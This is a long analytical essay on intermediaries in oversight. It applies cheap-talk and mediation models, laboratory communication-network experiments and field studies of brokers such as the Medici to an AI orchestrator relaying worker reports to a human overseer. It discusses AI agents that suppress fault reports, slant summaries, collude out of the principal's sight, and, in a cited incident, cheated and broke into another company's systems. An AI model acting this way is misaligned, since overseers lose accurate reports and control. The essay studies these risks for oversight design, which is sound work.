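Adding a second mediator can benefit the sender. If the first mediator blurs a report, the second may have reason to blur it further, which can cancel what the first hoped to gain. The first then does better by passing the report on intact. This favors mediators with different aims, since a second B with exactly the same aims as the first would have no reason to undo its work. Arieli and colleagues warn that intuitions from a single line of mediators fail even in simple branching networks, such as the one formed by H, B and four workers.

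### What a neutral mediator can add

A mediator with no stake in the outcome can improve on direct talk. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009), the informed party reports privately to a trusted mediator, who recommends an action that the receiver is free to reject. Merely relaying or censoring messages would not help, because the informed party could do that alone, so the best mediator also adds noise.

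If W3 wants one hour more than H, as before, a neutral B lets W3 safely report the exact figure. In 125 cases out of 126, B recommends a delay of 1 hour if the figure is under 24 minutes, 1.8 hours if it is between 24 minutes and 3.2 hours, and 6.6 hours if it is longer. In the remaining case, B ignores the figure and recommends 1 hour. Without this error, the figures that lead B to recommend 1 hour would average 12 minutes, and H would cut the delay to 12 minutes. The error raises that average to exactly one hour, so H has reason to follow the recommendation. W3 then gets the hour it wants when almost no delay is needed, which removes its motive to exaggerate.

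The gain is tiny. H's expected loss, measured as average squared error, falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

| Arrangement | Loss if W3 wants 1 hour more | Loss if W3 wants 3 hours more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H hears nothing | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| One round of direct talk | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| Best neutral mediator | 0.0300 | 0.0700 |
| Best binding rule | 0.0087 | 0.0540 |

When the gap is one hour, H does not need the mediator. Goltsman and colleagues show that when the bias is 1/8 or less (75 minutes in the example), W3 and H can do just as well through two rounds of direct talk. Between 1/8 and 1/2, a mediator beats any direct conversation of limited length, and above 1/2 no mediator can help. A mediator is therefore most useful when the worker and the overseer want quite different things, and even then it has to be neutral.

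Under a binding rule, H commits in advance to accept a decision. The best such rule lets W3 choose the delay, up to a cap of nine hours in the first column and seven in the second. H's loss is then far smaller, since a one-hour bias does less harm than a vague report. However, H gives up the power to overrule W3 below the cap, and that power is usually the reason for having an overseer.

A mediator that can check the facts can achieve different results from one that must rely on W3's word. Corrao and Dai illustrate this with a seller on an online platform with three possible buyers. A product suits either the first two buyers or only the third. The seller knows which, and wants as many sales as possible. Suppose one product in five suits the third buyer. Under the payoffs in their example, the seller can expect 2 sales by talking to buyers directly, about 2.3 through a platform that must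 rely on the seller's report, and 2.6 through a platform that can inspect the product. They prove that in this kind of setting, whenever a mediator that can verify improves on direct talk, one that cannot verify can never achieve the full gain. These gains go to the seller, and the buyers may not share in them.

### When the supervisor and the supervised make a deal

In the models so far, W3 can influence B only through its reports. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (a 1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1986), Tirole considers what happens when the two can strike a private bargain. A principal employs an agent and hires a supervisor to watch the agent. The supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence about the agent's work, which it can hide but cannot forge. If the evidence would hurt the agent, the agent can offer the supervisor a share of what it saves in return for hiding it.

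Suppose a human contractor would lose $100 if a skipped check came to light. The contractor will pay the supervisor up to $100 to keep quiet, so the principal must offer the supervisor at least that much for the evidence. Alternatively, the principal can change the contractor's terms so that concealment is worth less, but this usually weakens the contractor's incentive to work well. Tirole argues that such coalitions between supervisor and contractor can greatly reduce both communication within the organisation and the effort that goes into supervision.

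The economist Luis Garicano applied this literature to AI agents after an incident at OpenAI in which agents under test communicated with each other, cheated, and broke into another company's systems. His *OpenAI Thought It Was Testing Agents. It Had Founded an Organization* (2026) argues that the right individual incentives are not enough when agents can compensate each other out of the principal's sight. A worker who must swipe a card on leaving can't slip out early alone, but two workers can take turns swiping for each other. AI agents could compensate each other with information, credentials or help with a task. Developers should therefore ask whether any group of agents could make a deal its members would prefer to following the rules. Economists call a scheme that leaves no such deal "collusion-proof".

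Garicano's case differs from Tirole's in that the agents colluded with each other, and no supervisor took a share for keeping quiet. Applying the argument to an orchestrator or a judge model therefore also requires explaining why B would benefit from silence. One possible reason is a shared reward. If a developer trains B and the workers on whether the whole team finishes, B benefits from hiding W3's skipped check even if W3 offers nothing in return.

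### A case for the chain of command

Tirole's problem seems to call for a direct line from H to the workers. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2004) gives a reason not to have one. If managers and their subordinates have the same basic qualifications, an organisation can gain by replacing a weak manager with a stronger subordinate. Managers who foresee this may protect themselves by hiring weak subordinates. When all communication has to go through the manager, a talented subordinate is less of a threat, so the manager is more willing to recruit the best people available.

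This applies to B only if B chooses its own workers and acts to avoid replacement. Some orchestrators do decide which subagents to start. But if the company picks the worker models, B cannot choose bad ones, so the closed channel has no benefit and H still has the disadvantage of seeing everything through B. The same is true if nothing in B's training or instructions gives it a reason to avoid replacement.

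### When a second informant helps

H could also consult a second informant. In Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001), two experts who both know the facts speak in turn, and the second hears what the first says. H gains nothing by consulting both if they lean in the same direction, but always gains if they lean in opposite directions, and may then learn the whole truth if the experts can rebut each other. So if one informant wants the switch to go ahead tonight, a second who wants to wait is more useful to H than a second who is also in a hurry.

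Marco Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) shows that H can learn much more from experts when the decision has several parts. Suppose H must decide how long to delay and how many records to recheck. W3 wants too long a delay but doesn't care about the rechecking, while B wants too little rechecking but doesn't care about the delay. H can ask W3 about the rechecking and B about the delay, and both have reason to tell the truth. In the general model, H asks each expert about the aspects of the decision on which that expert's interests match its own. This works even when the conflicts are very large, as long as the experts know the facts and their biases do not point along the same line.

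Experts with the same bias can still be useful if H hears them separately. Ambrus and colleagues give an example that fits the delay. W3 wants one hour more than H and sends the same message, "under" or "over" three hours, to two intermediaries, each of whom wants eight hours more than H. Either one alone would always report "over". If both report at the same time, H can adopt a rule of no delay if they disagree. Both would be much worse off with no delay, so neither gains by lying when the other tells the truth.

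The rule fails if the two intermediaries lie together. When W3 says "under", both can report "over" and get 6.5 hours instead of 1.5, and H sees no disagreement. Two copies of one AI model might do this without coordinating, if their errors coincide. The rule is also rather strange, because H has to treat a conflict between the two reports as proof that no delay is needed, when an actual overseer would more likely investigate. The mathematics permits this belief only because the reports never conflict in equilibrium.

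Second routes also help when messages can travel both ways. Arieli and colleagues cite a result by Marie Laclau and co-authors on networks with two paths that share no intermediary. In these networks, the sender can find out whether someone altered a message on one path and, if so, resend it on the other. If W3 could reach H through W1 as well as through B, it could detect B's rewording and correct it. Even an honest second informant would add nothing if it knew about W3 only from B.

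### How well the assumptions fit AI systems

In all of these models, the broker has a stable aim. If B merely loses details at random, the theory does not apply, and the 47 per cent figure does not predict how many fault reports will go missing. Garicano defends treating AI agents as if they had aims by citing Milton Friedman's example of the billiard player, who plays as if solving the equations of motion. In his view, training selects agents that cheat without being caught, so it makes no practical difference whether they "really" intend to. That defence depends on how strongly training has selected for the assumed aim. If training repeatedly rewarded B for finishing work, it is reasonable to predict its reports from a preference for finishing. This is much less reasonable if B is a general-purpose model that a developer has just set up as an orchestrator with a page of instructions.

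In these models, the receiver usually knows the broker's aim as well. *Peddling Influence through Intermediaries* (Li 2010) relaxes this assumption by allowing intermediaries to be either honest or biased, and the biased ones also care about their reputation. A human broker who expects to keep working has reason to care about their reputation. An AI agent that starts each job with no memory of the last one does not carry a reputation in the same way, although the company that sells it does.

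H must also be a better statistician than most overseers are. To interpret silence correctly, H needs to know the underlying fault rate and B's policy, and to combine them by Bayes' rule every time. Laboratory experiments test whether people reason this way. The basic models also assume that H never runs out of time to read. Arieli and colleagues point to related work that treats an inattentive receiver as two parties with the same aims, one who blurs the information and one who acts on it. In that sense, an H who skims B's summaries is a second intermediary.

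However, a language model may be more truthful than the theory predicts. Crawford and Sobel's sender is vague because it would be tempted to exaggerate exact figures. If W3's training makes it report the exact delay even when exaggerating would serve its aims, H learns more than it could in any equilibrium of the model. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI evaluators slant their reports.

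The assumption that B keeps to a known policy may suit software better than people, because H can run the same version of B many times on tasks with planted faults and count the fault reports B passes on. If B suppresses 47 per cent of fault reports, it would pass on reports of all five faults in a five-fault test only about 4 times in 100. The count is out of date as soon as a supplier changes the model, and misleading from the start if B can tell planted faults from real ones.

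## Laboratory experiments with people

The brokers in economic models filter or distort messages because they gain by it. Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, studied groups whose members shared the goal of solving puzzles faster than other groups and had nothing to gain from a false message. Leavitt published the results as a journal article in 1951.

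Leavitt seated 100 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in groups of five around a table, with partitions between them. Each student had a card showing five of six symbols, and only one symbol was on all five cards. The students could not talk but could pass written notes through slots. A problem ended when all five had thrown a switch for the symbol they believed was on every card. Each group worked through 15 problems in about 50 minutes.

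By blocking some of the slots, Leavitt controlled who could write to whom. Five groups worked in each of four networks:

```
Circle:   A – B – C – D – E – (back to A)
Chain:    A – B – C – D – E
Y:        A – C,  B – C,  C – D – E
Wheel:    A – C,  B – C,  D – C,  E – C
```

The wheel has the same layout as the network of H, B and the workers, but with one fewer worker. Leavitt decided who sat where, so differences between C and the others come from their positions.

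Afterwards, Leavitt asked everyone whether their group had had a leader. In the wheel, 23 of 25 people named C and the other two named nobody. C got 17 of the 20 votes cast in the Y and 12 of 18 in the chain. In the circle, only about half named anyone, and their votes were spread over all five seats. Some people at C in the chain tried to avoid leading by passing everything to a neighbour for a decision, and Leavitt describes one who gradually realised that "like it or not he was the key".

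| Average per group or member | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest correct solution (seconds) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages in a correct solution | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors over 15 problems | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors never corrected | 6.4 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the group's answers at the end (out of 5) | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
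| Enjoyment of own job (out of 100) | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

Leavitt had expected the circle to be fastest, because in theory it needs only three rounds of messages. But its members never settled on who should collect the symbols, and the wheel at its best was clearly faster. Leavitt doubted that the experiment was a fair test of speed, though, because participants spent most of the time writing and passing cards.

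Enjoyment in the wheel was low on average but differed greatly by seat. People in the central seat, C, rated their enjoyment 97 out of 100, while the averages for the four outer seats ranged from 20 to 42.5.

### A mistake in the middle

One confused group made 34 of the 49 errors in the wheel. Many of Leavitt's subjects had discovered that they could write down only the missing symbol, because each card lacked just one of the six. In this group, C did not understand the shortcut. C apparently mistook these notes for answers, threw the matching switch, and sent the wrong symbol to everybody else as the solution. The group needed a few problems to sort this out.

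Leavitt noted that one misreading by C would produce at least three further errors, because the others had good reason to accept what C sent them. Every wrong symbol was on four of the five cards, so only one member of the group could tell from their own card that it was wrong. In the customer records example, H has no information of their own to test an answer against unless H checks the database.

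People in the circle made more mistakes, but they corrected 61 per cent of them, compared with 37 per cent in the chain and 38 per cent in the Y. The wheel's rate was higher still, but most of its corrections came from the confused group. Circle members sent 24 notes pointing out that an answer could not be right, while chain members sent five. A person in the circle hears from two sides and can notice when they disagree. About as many errors went uncorrected in the chain as in the circle, but people in the chain were more confident in their answers.

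With only five groups in each network, chance could explain some of these gaps. The difference in confidence between the circle and the wheel only approached statistical significance, and Leavitt was not sure that the difference in self-correction was real.

The shortcut also spread less reliably in the wheel groups than in the circle groups. In both circle groups where somebody thought of it, all five members adopted it. It came up in four wheel groups but reached everyone in only one of them, and in at least one wheel group a member who suggested it was ordered not to use it. These are too few groups to prove that a central position blocks new methods, but an orchestrator could easily block them, since a worker agent with a better method can tell only the orchestrator.

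### The network or the organising

The wheel might have done well because its lines of communication suited the task, or because it left the members only one sensible way to organise. Guetzkow and Simon (1955), in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, used the same kind of task to distinguish between these explanations. They added a network in which everyone could write to everyone. Between problems, they let the groups exchange notes about how to divide the work.

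Groups that found an efficient division of labour ended up solving problems at about the same speed, whichever network they used. Circle groups seldom found one. The network mattered mostly because it made organising easier or harder.

Extra time does not always solve this problem. Shaw and Rothschild (1956), in *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets*, kept groups in the same network for several days. Groups with every line open mostly settled into a routine in which each member wrote to all the others, and groups in a star worked through the centre. Groups in which each person could reach several but not all of the others appeared completely disorganised.

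These results weaken one argument for sending everything through an orchestrator. If the wheel's advantage is that everyone quickly learns their role, a developer can assign the roles in writing and leave the other lines of communication open. Shaw and Rothschild's disorganised groups are a reason to do both, since opening a few extra lines without saying what they are for may slow the team without improving oversight.

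### Why the person in the centre can be weak

In *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (1983), the sociologists Karen Cook, Richard Emerson, Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi had people bargain over points instead of pooling information. Two connected people could split 24 points if they agreed on how to divide them. Each person could make only one deal per round, so anyone without a partner got nothing.

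The five-person network they tested was in effect Leavitt's chain, A – B – C – D – E. C has the highest betweenness (4, compared with 3 for B and D and 0 for A and E), but B and D were the most powerful.

At most two deals can happen in a round, and each involves either B or D, so one of A, C and E is always left out. For example, if A and B split their points evenly, and C and D do the same, E earns nothing. E then offers D 14 points in the next round. D drops C, who now has to beat E's offer or win B away from A. In an interactive simulation of such networks (Bonacich, 2011, in *Exchange Networks*), people who were left out raise their offers, and people who made a deal lower theirs. The shares of B and D go up because they always have a partner. C has two possible partners, but each can deal with someone else instead.

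In Leavitt's chain, C was usually seen as the leader. The bargaining experiment used the same lines, but its subjects made deals, while Leavitt's exchanged information. Leavitt's subjects needed every card, so a note from A could not replace one from E, whereas a bargainer could replace a deal with C by making one with A. Centrality was a fair guide to influence in Leavitt's experiment but a poor one in the bargaining experiment, so we need to know whether one contact can replace another before treating a betweenness score as a measure of power. An overseer who needs to hear about all four workers is closer to Leavitt's case, because good news from W1 does not make up for silence about W3.

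People's alternatives do not determine how much they use their power, either. *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* dealt with negotiated bargains. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* compared these with exchanges that involve no binding agreement, and predicted that people would use their power less without one. The experiment supported the reasoning behind this prediction but only some of the specific forecasts. H and B do not negotiate a price for each report, so the research's findings on the value of having alternatives apply to them, but its findings on the size of the share a broker would take do not.

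### Bad news on its way up

In Leavitt's groups, the information on a person's card didn't make them look bad, but people in organisations often have to report their own mistakes to somebody who can punish them.

In *Information Filtration in Organizations* (1974), Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts ran three experiments in which people played members of an organisation and chose what to pass on to others. Their choices depended on whether the information went up, down or sideways, and on how much they trusted the person receiving it. They were more willing to send favourable news upward than unfavourable news. In *The Intentional Distortion of Information in Organizational Communication* (1978), O'Reilly combined a laboratory experiment with field research and found that people who distrusted the receiver withheld more information, especially when it reflected badly on themselves.

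If W3 were a person, the skipped integrity check would be the item it was most tempted to leave out. A human B responsible for the schedule would have a similar reason to omit it. Trust helped in these experiments because people who trusted the receiver had less to fear from being candid. An AI agent has no career to protect, so a manager cannot assume that trust would make it more candid too.

People also filter bad news when they have no boss to fear. In a field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (O'Neal, Levine and Frank, 1979) left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Each card carried good or bad news for a stranger, and the news was either important or trivial. Finders returned more of the cards with good news, but only when the news was important. This is a problem for oversight because important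 bad news is what the overseer, H, most needs to receive.

People can slant a message in subtler ways than leaving something out. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974), in *Transmission of Attitude-Relevant Information Through a Communication Chain*, asked female college students to summarise a speech about legalising marijuana for a discussion partner who seemed to be for or against it. Other people who read the summaries judged the original speech to be more favourable to legalisation when the summary was addressed to an apparent supporter. The slant was clearer when more time had passed between hearing the speech and summarising it.

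This resembles B's problem more closely than the experiments on hierarchy do. The students had little to gain, but their readers still formed a different idea of the source. If B has learned to be agreeable, and H has made it clear that the switch should happen tonight, B might slant its summary the same way. The effect of delay suggests that it would help if B could see W3's report while writing its summary, though a language model does not forget the way a student does.

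In the fault-report example, the 47 per cent limit on what B could suppress depended on H interpreting silence correctly. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested how well people do this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number and could reveal it truthfully or withhold it. Players tended to withhold low numbers, and when they did, the people guessing the number were not suspicious enough and guessed too high. If an overseer makes the same mistake, B can suppress more.

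The stakes in these experiments were small. A student who hides something from an imaginary superior risks nothing, and an overseer protecting a real company's records might question silence more closely. Laboratory results are better evidence of whether a tendency exists and what affects it than of how often it occurs at work.

### A go-between that helped

The noise that a neutral mediator adds can help the receiver, as it did when H had to choose a delay. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) gives a theoretical example with only two possible decisions. A chief operating officer must decide whether to close a branch, and knows only that two in three branches are viable. The branch manager knows whether this one is. The manager also decides whether to buy new equipment, which makes sense only if the branch is viable, but cares more about keeping the branch open than about the equipment.

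If the officer can see the purchase directly, the manager of a failing branch will copy whatever a viable branch does. The officer learns nothing, keeps the branch open, and is right two times in three. In the alternative arrangement, only a neutral middle manager sees the purchase and reports to the officer. If the branch buys the equipment, the report is always "fine". If it does not, the report is "fine" half the time and "bad" half the time. The manager of a failing branch can then skip the purchase and still have an even chance of staying open. Under the payoffs in the example, that chance is just enough to stop the manager from pretending. The officer closes the branch after a "bad" report and is right five times in six.

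Andreas Blume, Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim (2023) tested mediated communication on people in *Mediated Talk*. In their experiment, a neutral mediator that followed a fixed rule helped the receiver.

B may be neither neutral nor bound by a fixed rule. Even if it were both, W3 already reports its failed copies and skipped check in full, so making the report less precise would only give H less information.

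## Field studies of human brokers

Brokers in the field have far more at stake than Leavitt's students did, but researchers cannot choose who becomes one.

### The Medici and their supporters

Cosimo de' Medici, a banker, took control of the government of Florence in 1434, and his family dominated the city for three centuries. *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (Padgett and Ansell, 1993) traces the success of Cosimo's party to the lack of connections between its members.

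Padgett and Ansell identified 215 families in Florence's political elite. Dale Kent's history of the period recorded at least one marriage or business tie to another elite family for 92 of them. Padgett and Ansell distinguished nine kinds of tie, including marriages, trade, business partnerships, bank jobs and personal loans.

The Medici party and its opponents, whom historians call the oligarchs, were about equally wealthy. Median family wealth was 20,874 florins among the Medici party and 21,053 among the oligarchs. The oligarchs came from older families on average, but only because they had few "new men", the Florentine term for families who had recently gained the right to hold office.

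Marriage and business ties predicted party membership much better. Padgett and Ansell grouped families that had similar ties to outsiders, without looking at party membership. In one set of groups, families had regular access to the rest of the elite only through the Medici, and 93 per cent of these families joined the Medici party.

Members of the Medici party had few ties to each other. Freeman's betweenness can also measure how much a whole network depends on its centre, from 0 when everyone is equally placed to 1 for a perfect star such as H, B and the four workers. For marriages, the Medici party scored 0.36 and the oligarchs 0.18. For business ties and loans, the Medici party scored 0.43 and the oligarchs 0.20.

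The Medici had two groups of supporters. They married into old families from other parts of the city and did business with new men who lived nearby. Within their own quarter of Florence, they had 14 per cent of their marriages and 59 per cent of their business ties. The old families looked down on the new men, who resented them, and the two groups seldom met.

Padgett and Ansell argue that this gave the Medici control in several ways. Supporters needed them to reach the rest of the elite, and any sensitive message within the party had to go through them. Discontented supporters could not easily organise a revolt because they had no independent way to coordinate and little reason to trust each other. Each half could also believe that the Medici were really on its side, since the new men saw them as champions and the old families saw them as their own kind making a tactical alliance.

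Cosimo did not have to lie to either half. He rarely spoke in public, and he typically ended private meetings with something like "Yes my son, I shall look into that". Padgett and Ansell use "robust action" to mean conduct that people can interpret in different ways and that keeps the actor's options open. B could have a similar effect by reporting "copying complete, with exceptions noted". A hurried overseer would read this as permission to switch databases, and a cautious one as a reason to ask questions.

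The two parties' networks also affected how quickly they could act. In September 1434, while Cosimo was in exile in Venice, the oligarchs' leader Rinaldo Albizzi told his supporters to bring their troops to a square and seize the city hall. Only some came, and in Padgett and Ansell's account, those who did looked to each other, hesitated and drifted away. The Medici's supporters immediately went to defend the government, and Cosimo had sent them secret orders from exile.

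The oligarchs' many direct ties kept them from depending on one broker, but exposed each family to conflicting advice when it had to decide quickly. H might face the same problem with four direct lines and a 6 p.m. deadline. But H mainly needs to find out about faults, and conflicting reports from the workers would at least show that something needed checking.

### Whether the network created the party

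Comparing new men with each other gives the best evidence that the ties mattered. Of those with business ties to the Medici, 90 per cent became active supporters. Padgett and Ansell report no great enthusiasm among new men without such ties, so being a newcomer was not enough to make a family join.

They also argue that Cosimo did not design the network. After a workers' revolt in 1378, the oligarchs refused to marry into families that had sympathised with it, which left those families isolated and available to the Medici. Between 1424 and 1433, ruinous war taxes led new men to seek powerful patrons. The other leading families had shut them out, and only the Medici were free to help. On this account, Cosimo was late to notice the political value of these connections. A developer who puts an orchestrator between overseers and other AI systems for convenience could likewise give it a great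 deal of control without anyone intending to.

However, politics also shaped the network. Fathers arranged elite marriages partly as political alliances. All four Medici marriages that Padgett and Ansell date to the early 1430s were with families in a single quarter of the city, where the oligarchs had left an opening. These marriages were probably part of the struggle for power, so they are weak evidence that existing ties determined who joined which side. The order of events is also uncertain, because exact dates survive for only about a third of the marriages in the data.

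Kent identified Medici supporters mainly from letters to and from the Medici. That method could miss supporters who dealt only with other supporters, making the party look more centered on the Medici than it was. The use of letters cannot explain the whole pattern, though, since most of the data on business ties come from tax registers.

Money is a rival explanation for Cosimo's takeover, since his bank lent heavily to the city during the wars and he came to look like its financial saviour. Padgett and Ansell reply that the Alberti family had been the pope's bankers before the Medici and still ended up in exile. This shows that a rich bank was not sufficient, but it doesn't show that Cosimo could have won without one. Because there was only one takeover, we can't test whether the same money with a different network would have led to the same result.

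### Managers in an electronics company

Researchers can compare many brokers within a modern company. Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, studied the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company in 2001. In an online survey, 455 of them named the people with whom they discussed supply-chain issues and estimated how often those people talked to each other.

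Burt used the answers to calculate each manager's constraint, a score of up to 100 that is low for people who connect separate groups. He gave a score of 100 to 193 managers whom no other supply-chain manager had named, assuming they had a small local circle. Treating them as a separate category did not change the results.

The company had several business units around a headquarters, with many gaps between the units for brokers to bridge. Of the 514 discussion ties among its 89 most senior supply-chain people, only 15 directly connected managers in different units. Removing the headquarters staff from the network lengthened the average path between two of these people from 3.2 steps to 5.2.

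Brokers did better in most of the ways that Burt measured:

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Salary, directors and vice presidents | About $690 lower for each extra point of constraint |
| Salary, senior managers | About $220 lower for each extra point |
| Salary, two lowest ranks | No clear relation |
| Rated "outstanding" two years running | 32 per cent at a constraint of 10, against 16 per cent overall |
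| Promotion or above-average raise | 68 per cent at a constraint of 10, 28 per cent at 100 |

The salary figures are adjusted for rank, age, education, type of work and location. The other percentages are predictions from a statistical model that adjusts for age.

The survey also asked each manager for one change that would improve the supply chain. Two senior executives rated the ideas on a five-point scale without seeing who had proposed them. Ideas from the least constrained third of managers averaged 2.4, and both executives dismissed 14 per cent of them as not worth rating or of the lowest value. Ideas from the most constrained third averaged 1.5, and both executives dismissed 43 per cent. The relation held among managers of the same rank and education.

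The judges may also have favoured brokers' ideas because they ran large units and worried about coordination between units, a topic that managers with contacts elsewhere were likely to write about. Burt doubted that this explained the result, but acknowledged that it would take an experiment to settle the question.

These outcomes all measure how well brokers did, not whether the people they connected were well informed. A manager could earn a raise by passing accurate news between two units or by telling each unit what suited the manager. Burt mentions research on people who profited from similar positions in organised crime and fraud.

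Managers mostly discussed their ideas with the colleagues they were already closest to. Ten months after the survey, Burt showed the head of supply-chain operations 100 of the ideas, chosen for their high ratings or the seniority of the managers who proposed them. The head of operations knew of only 16 managers who had tried to win support for their ideas. Burt concluded that the company rewarded people for good ideas but lost much of the benefit because the ideas stayed within existing groups.

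Nobody had to hide anything for this to happen. Similarly, B might see that W1 has found a fix for the timeout that stopped W3's integrity check, but never mention it because B's instructions ask only for progress reports. H and W3 would both be worse off, and checking B's statements for accuracy would reveal no errors.

### Influence and staying out of the dispute

Cosimo's reputation for responding to other people's requests made it hard to accuse him of ruling for his own benefit. Padgett and Ansell see a general conflict between being a judge and being a boss, because people accept a judge's rules only while they believe the judge has no stake in the result.

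In *A Dilemma of State Power* (1994), Roberto Fernandez and Roger Gould found a related pattern in American health policy. They used survey data on which government bodies and private organisations trying to shape national policy communicated with each other, and which ones the others considered influential. They then counted how often each organisation could act in each of the five brokerage roles, including coordinator and liaison.

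Organisations in brokerage positions were generally seen as more influential. For government bodies, however, this depended on the role. As itinerant brokers or liaisons, which belong to neither party's group, they gained influence only if they stayed out of the policy disputes. The dilemma in the title is that such a body has influence as long as it doesn't openly use its position to get what it wants.

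This evidence concerns reputation, which may differ from actual influence over decisions. It is also uncertain whether being a broker makes an agency influential. Organisations may seek out an agency because it is already influential, and those contacts then make it a broker.

Even so, the finding suggests that appearing neutral can increase a broker's leverage. An agency that takes no public position can still choose which messages to pass on, so appearing neutral does not make it accurate. If B openly recommends switching databases tonight, H can see which way B leans and discount its report. H may trust B more if it only writes that 99.3 per cent of the records copied successfully, because B then seems to have no opinion. A rule that forbids B to make recommendations could therefore increase its leverage without making its reports more complete.

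### Where bridging does not pay

In *When Brokers May Not Work*, Zhixing Xiao and Anne Tsui (2007) tested the theory of structural holes in Chinese high-tech firms. They expected it to fail in firms where employees felt strongly committed to the organisation and to each other. In those firms, people whose contacts were unconnected tended to have worse career outcomes, such as lower pay, and people who brought their contacts together did better.

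Xiao and Tsui argue that a cooperative culture removes both of the broker's advantages. Colleagues disapprove of someone who exploits the lack of contact between them, so control brings little benefit. They also share information freely, so the broker seldom knows much that others don't. A broker's position can therefore help a career in one company and harm it in another.

Disapproval would do little to restrain B, because B has no career to damage and its workers cannot exchange information with each other. The habit of sharing information could carry over if the company gives the workers and H a channel that B does not control.

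Another threat to human brokers is that the people they connect may not trust them. *Stabilizing Brokerage*, by Katherine Stovel, Benjamin Golub and Eva Meyersson Milgrom (2011), reviews sociological and economic work on this problem. Each side has reason to suspect the broker of favouring the other or profiting from both. If the two sides come to know each other well enough, they can also do without the broker.

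Stovel and colleagues describe three arrangements that can keep brokerage going. Social isolation keeps the broker apart from both groups, so it has no friends to favour. In broker capture, the broker becomes attached to one side. Organisational grafting builds the brokering organisation onto relationships people already trust. Stovel and colleagues think grafting may work best, but it requires the most from surrounding institutions.

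A stable arrangement may still be dishonest. A captured broker may last for years because one side finds it useful, while the other receives slanted information. B's position is also more secure than a human broker's, because the workers cannot bypass B even if they distrust it.

### Who becomes a broker

Able people may do well and also collect contacts in many groups, in which case their success would be wrongly attributed to their networks. Among 114 managers in Burt's study who had completed the company's leadership programme, those with low constraint had earned better grades. But when Burt compared networks and grades as predictors of how highly the judges rated a manager's idea, only the network mattered. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, though a course grade is a rough measure of ability and leaves out qualities such as charm and ambition.

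Success can also create a network. In the same company, directors and vice presidents had an average constraint of about 30, compared with 74 for managers in the lowest rank. A promotion brings invitations to meetings with other departments. Burt compared people of the same rank, and some of the promotions and raises he measured came after the survey, so they could not have produced the networks it recorded. But a manager whom senior people have already picked out for promotion may start meeting with other departments well before the new job is official. Burt was careful about cause and described networks as "a context for action."

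In some organisations, leaders choose the brokers. *Cultivating Effective Brokers* (Camp, 2017) examines political parties that rely on local brokers, using a formal model and a survey experiment with party members in Argentina. Party leaders need capable brokers, but capable brokers can also threaten the party's stability or election results. A leader who worries about this might pass over the most capable candidate.

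A company can test for selection directly by putting the same model in B's position and then in W3's, which Burt could not do with a vice president.

### What brokers heard and what they passed on

To measure filtering or distortion, a researcher has to know both what a broker received and what the broker passed on. The major field studies did not collect this information. Detailed records of political debates in Florence survive, but Cosimo seldom spoke in those debates and conducted most of his business in private. Burt knew whom managers had discussed their ideas with, but not what they had said. Fernandez and Gould knew which organisations communicated, but not whether an agency repeated a message accurately.

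In *Access, Activation, and Influence*, Paquin Morel and Coburn used network data and interviews to study people who train mathematics teachers, including what the brokers among them talked about. Brokers employed by school districts typically discussed the logistics of the training, while brokers outside the districts often discussed mathematics itself. A network map alone would not reveal this difference. But knowing the topic of a conversation is not enough to tell whether someone reported it faithfully afterwards.

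Such comparisons are scarce partly because most conversations leave no transcript, and the people on either side of a gap may never meet to compare their recollections. A broker who distorts messages also has good reason to refuse to take part in a study. The available samples may therefore contain too few dishonest brokers, and interviews with brokers would not reveal how many are missing.

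## Experiments on how faithfully AI systems report on others

Researchers can compare what an AI system was told with what it passed on and count the differences, which historians cannot do for Cosimo de' Medici. In most of these experiments, the model only has to shorten a text and has no conflict of interest.

### Summaries that claim too much

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) checked whether 4,900 summaries by ten language models drew broader conclusions than the scientific texts they summarized. The texts were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals.

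A model could broaden a conclusion in three ways: by turning a finding about particular patients into a claim about patients in general, by changing a past-tense result to the present tense, or by turning a description into a recommendation. One abstract reported that a diabetes drug, at two stated weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

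Across all the models, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. The table shows the newer models' results on 100 medical abstracts, 80 with narrow conclusions and 20 with broad ones.

| Model | Narrow conclusions broadened (of 80) | The same, when told to avoid inaccuracies | Broad conclusions narrowed (of 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 | 2 |
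| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 | 3 |

Losing detail can distort a text in a consistent direction, because qualifications are details and a claim gets stronger without them. ChatGPT-4o broadened 60 per cent of the narrow conclusions and narrowed 15 per cent of the broad ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 18 per cent and narrowed 15 per cent, so a model can condense a text without a strong bias in either direction.

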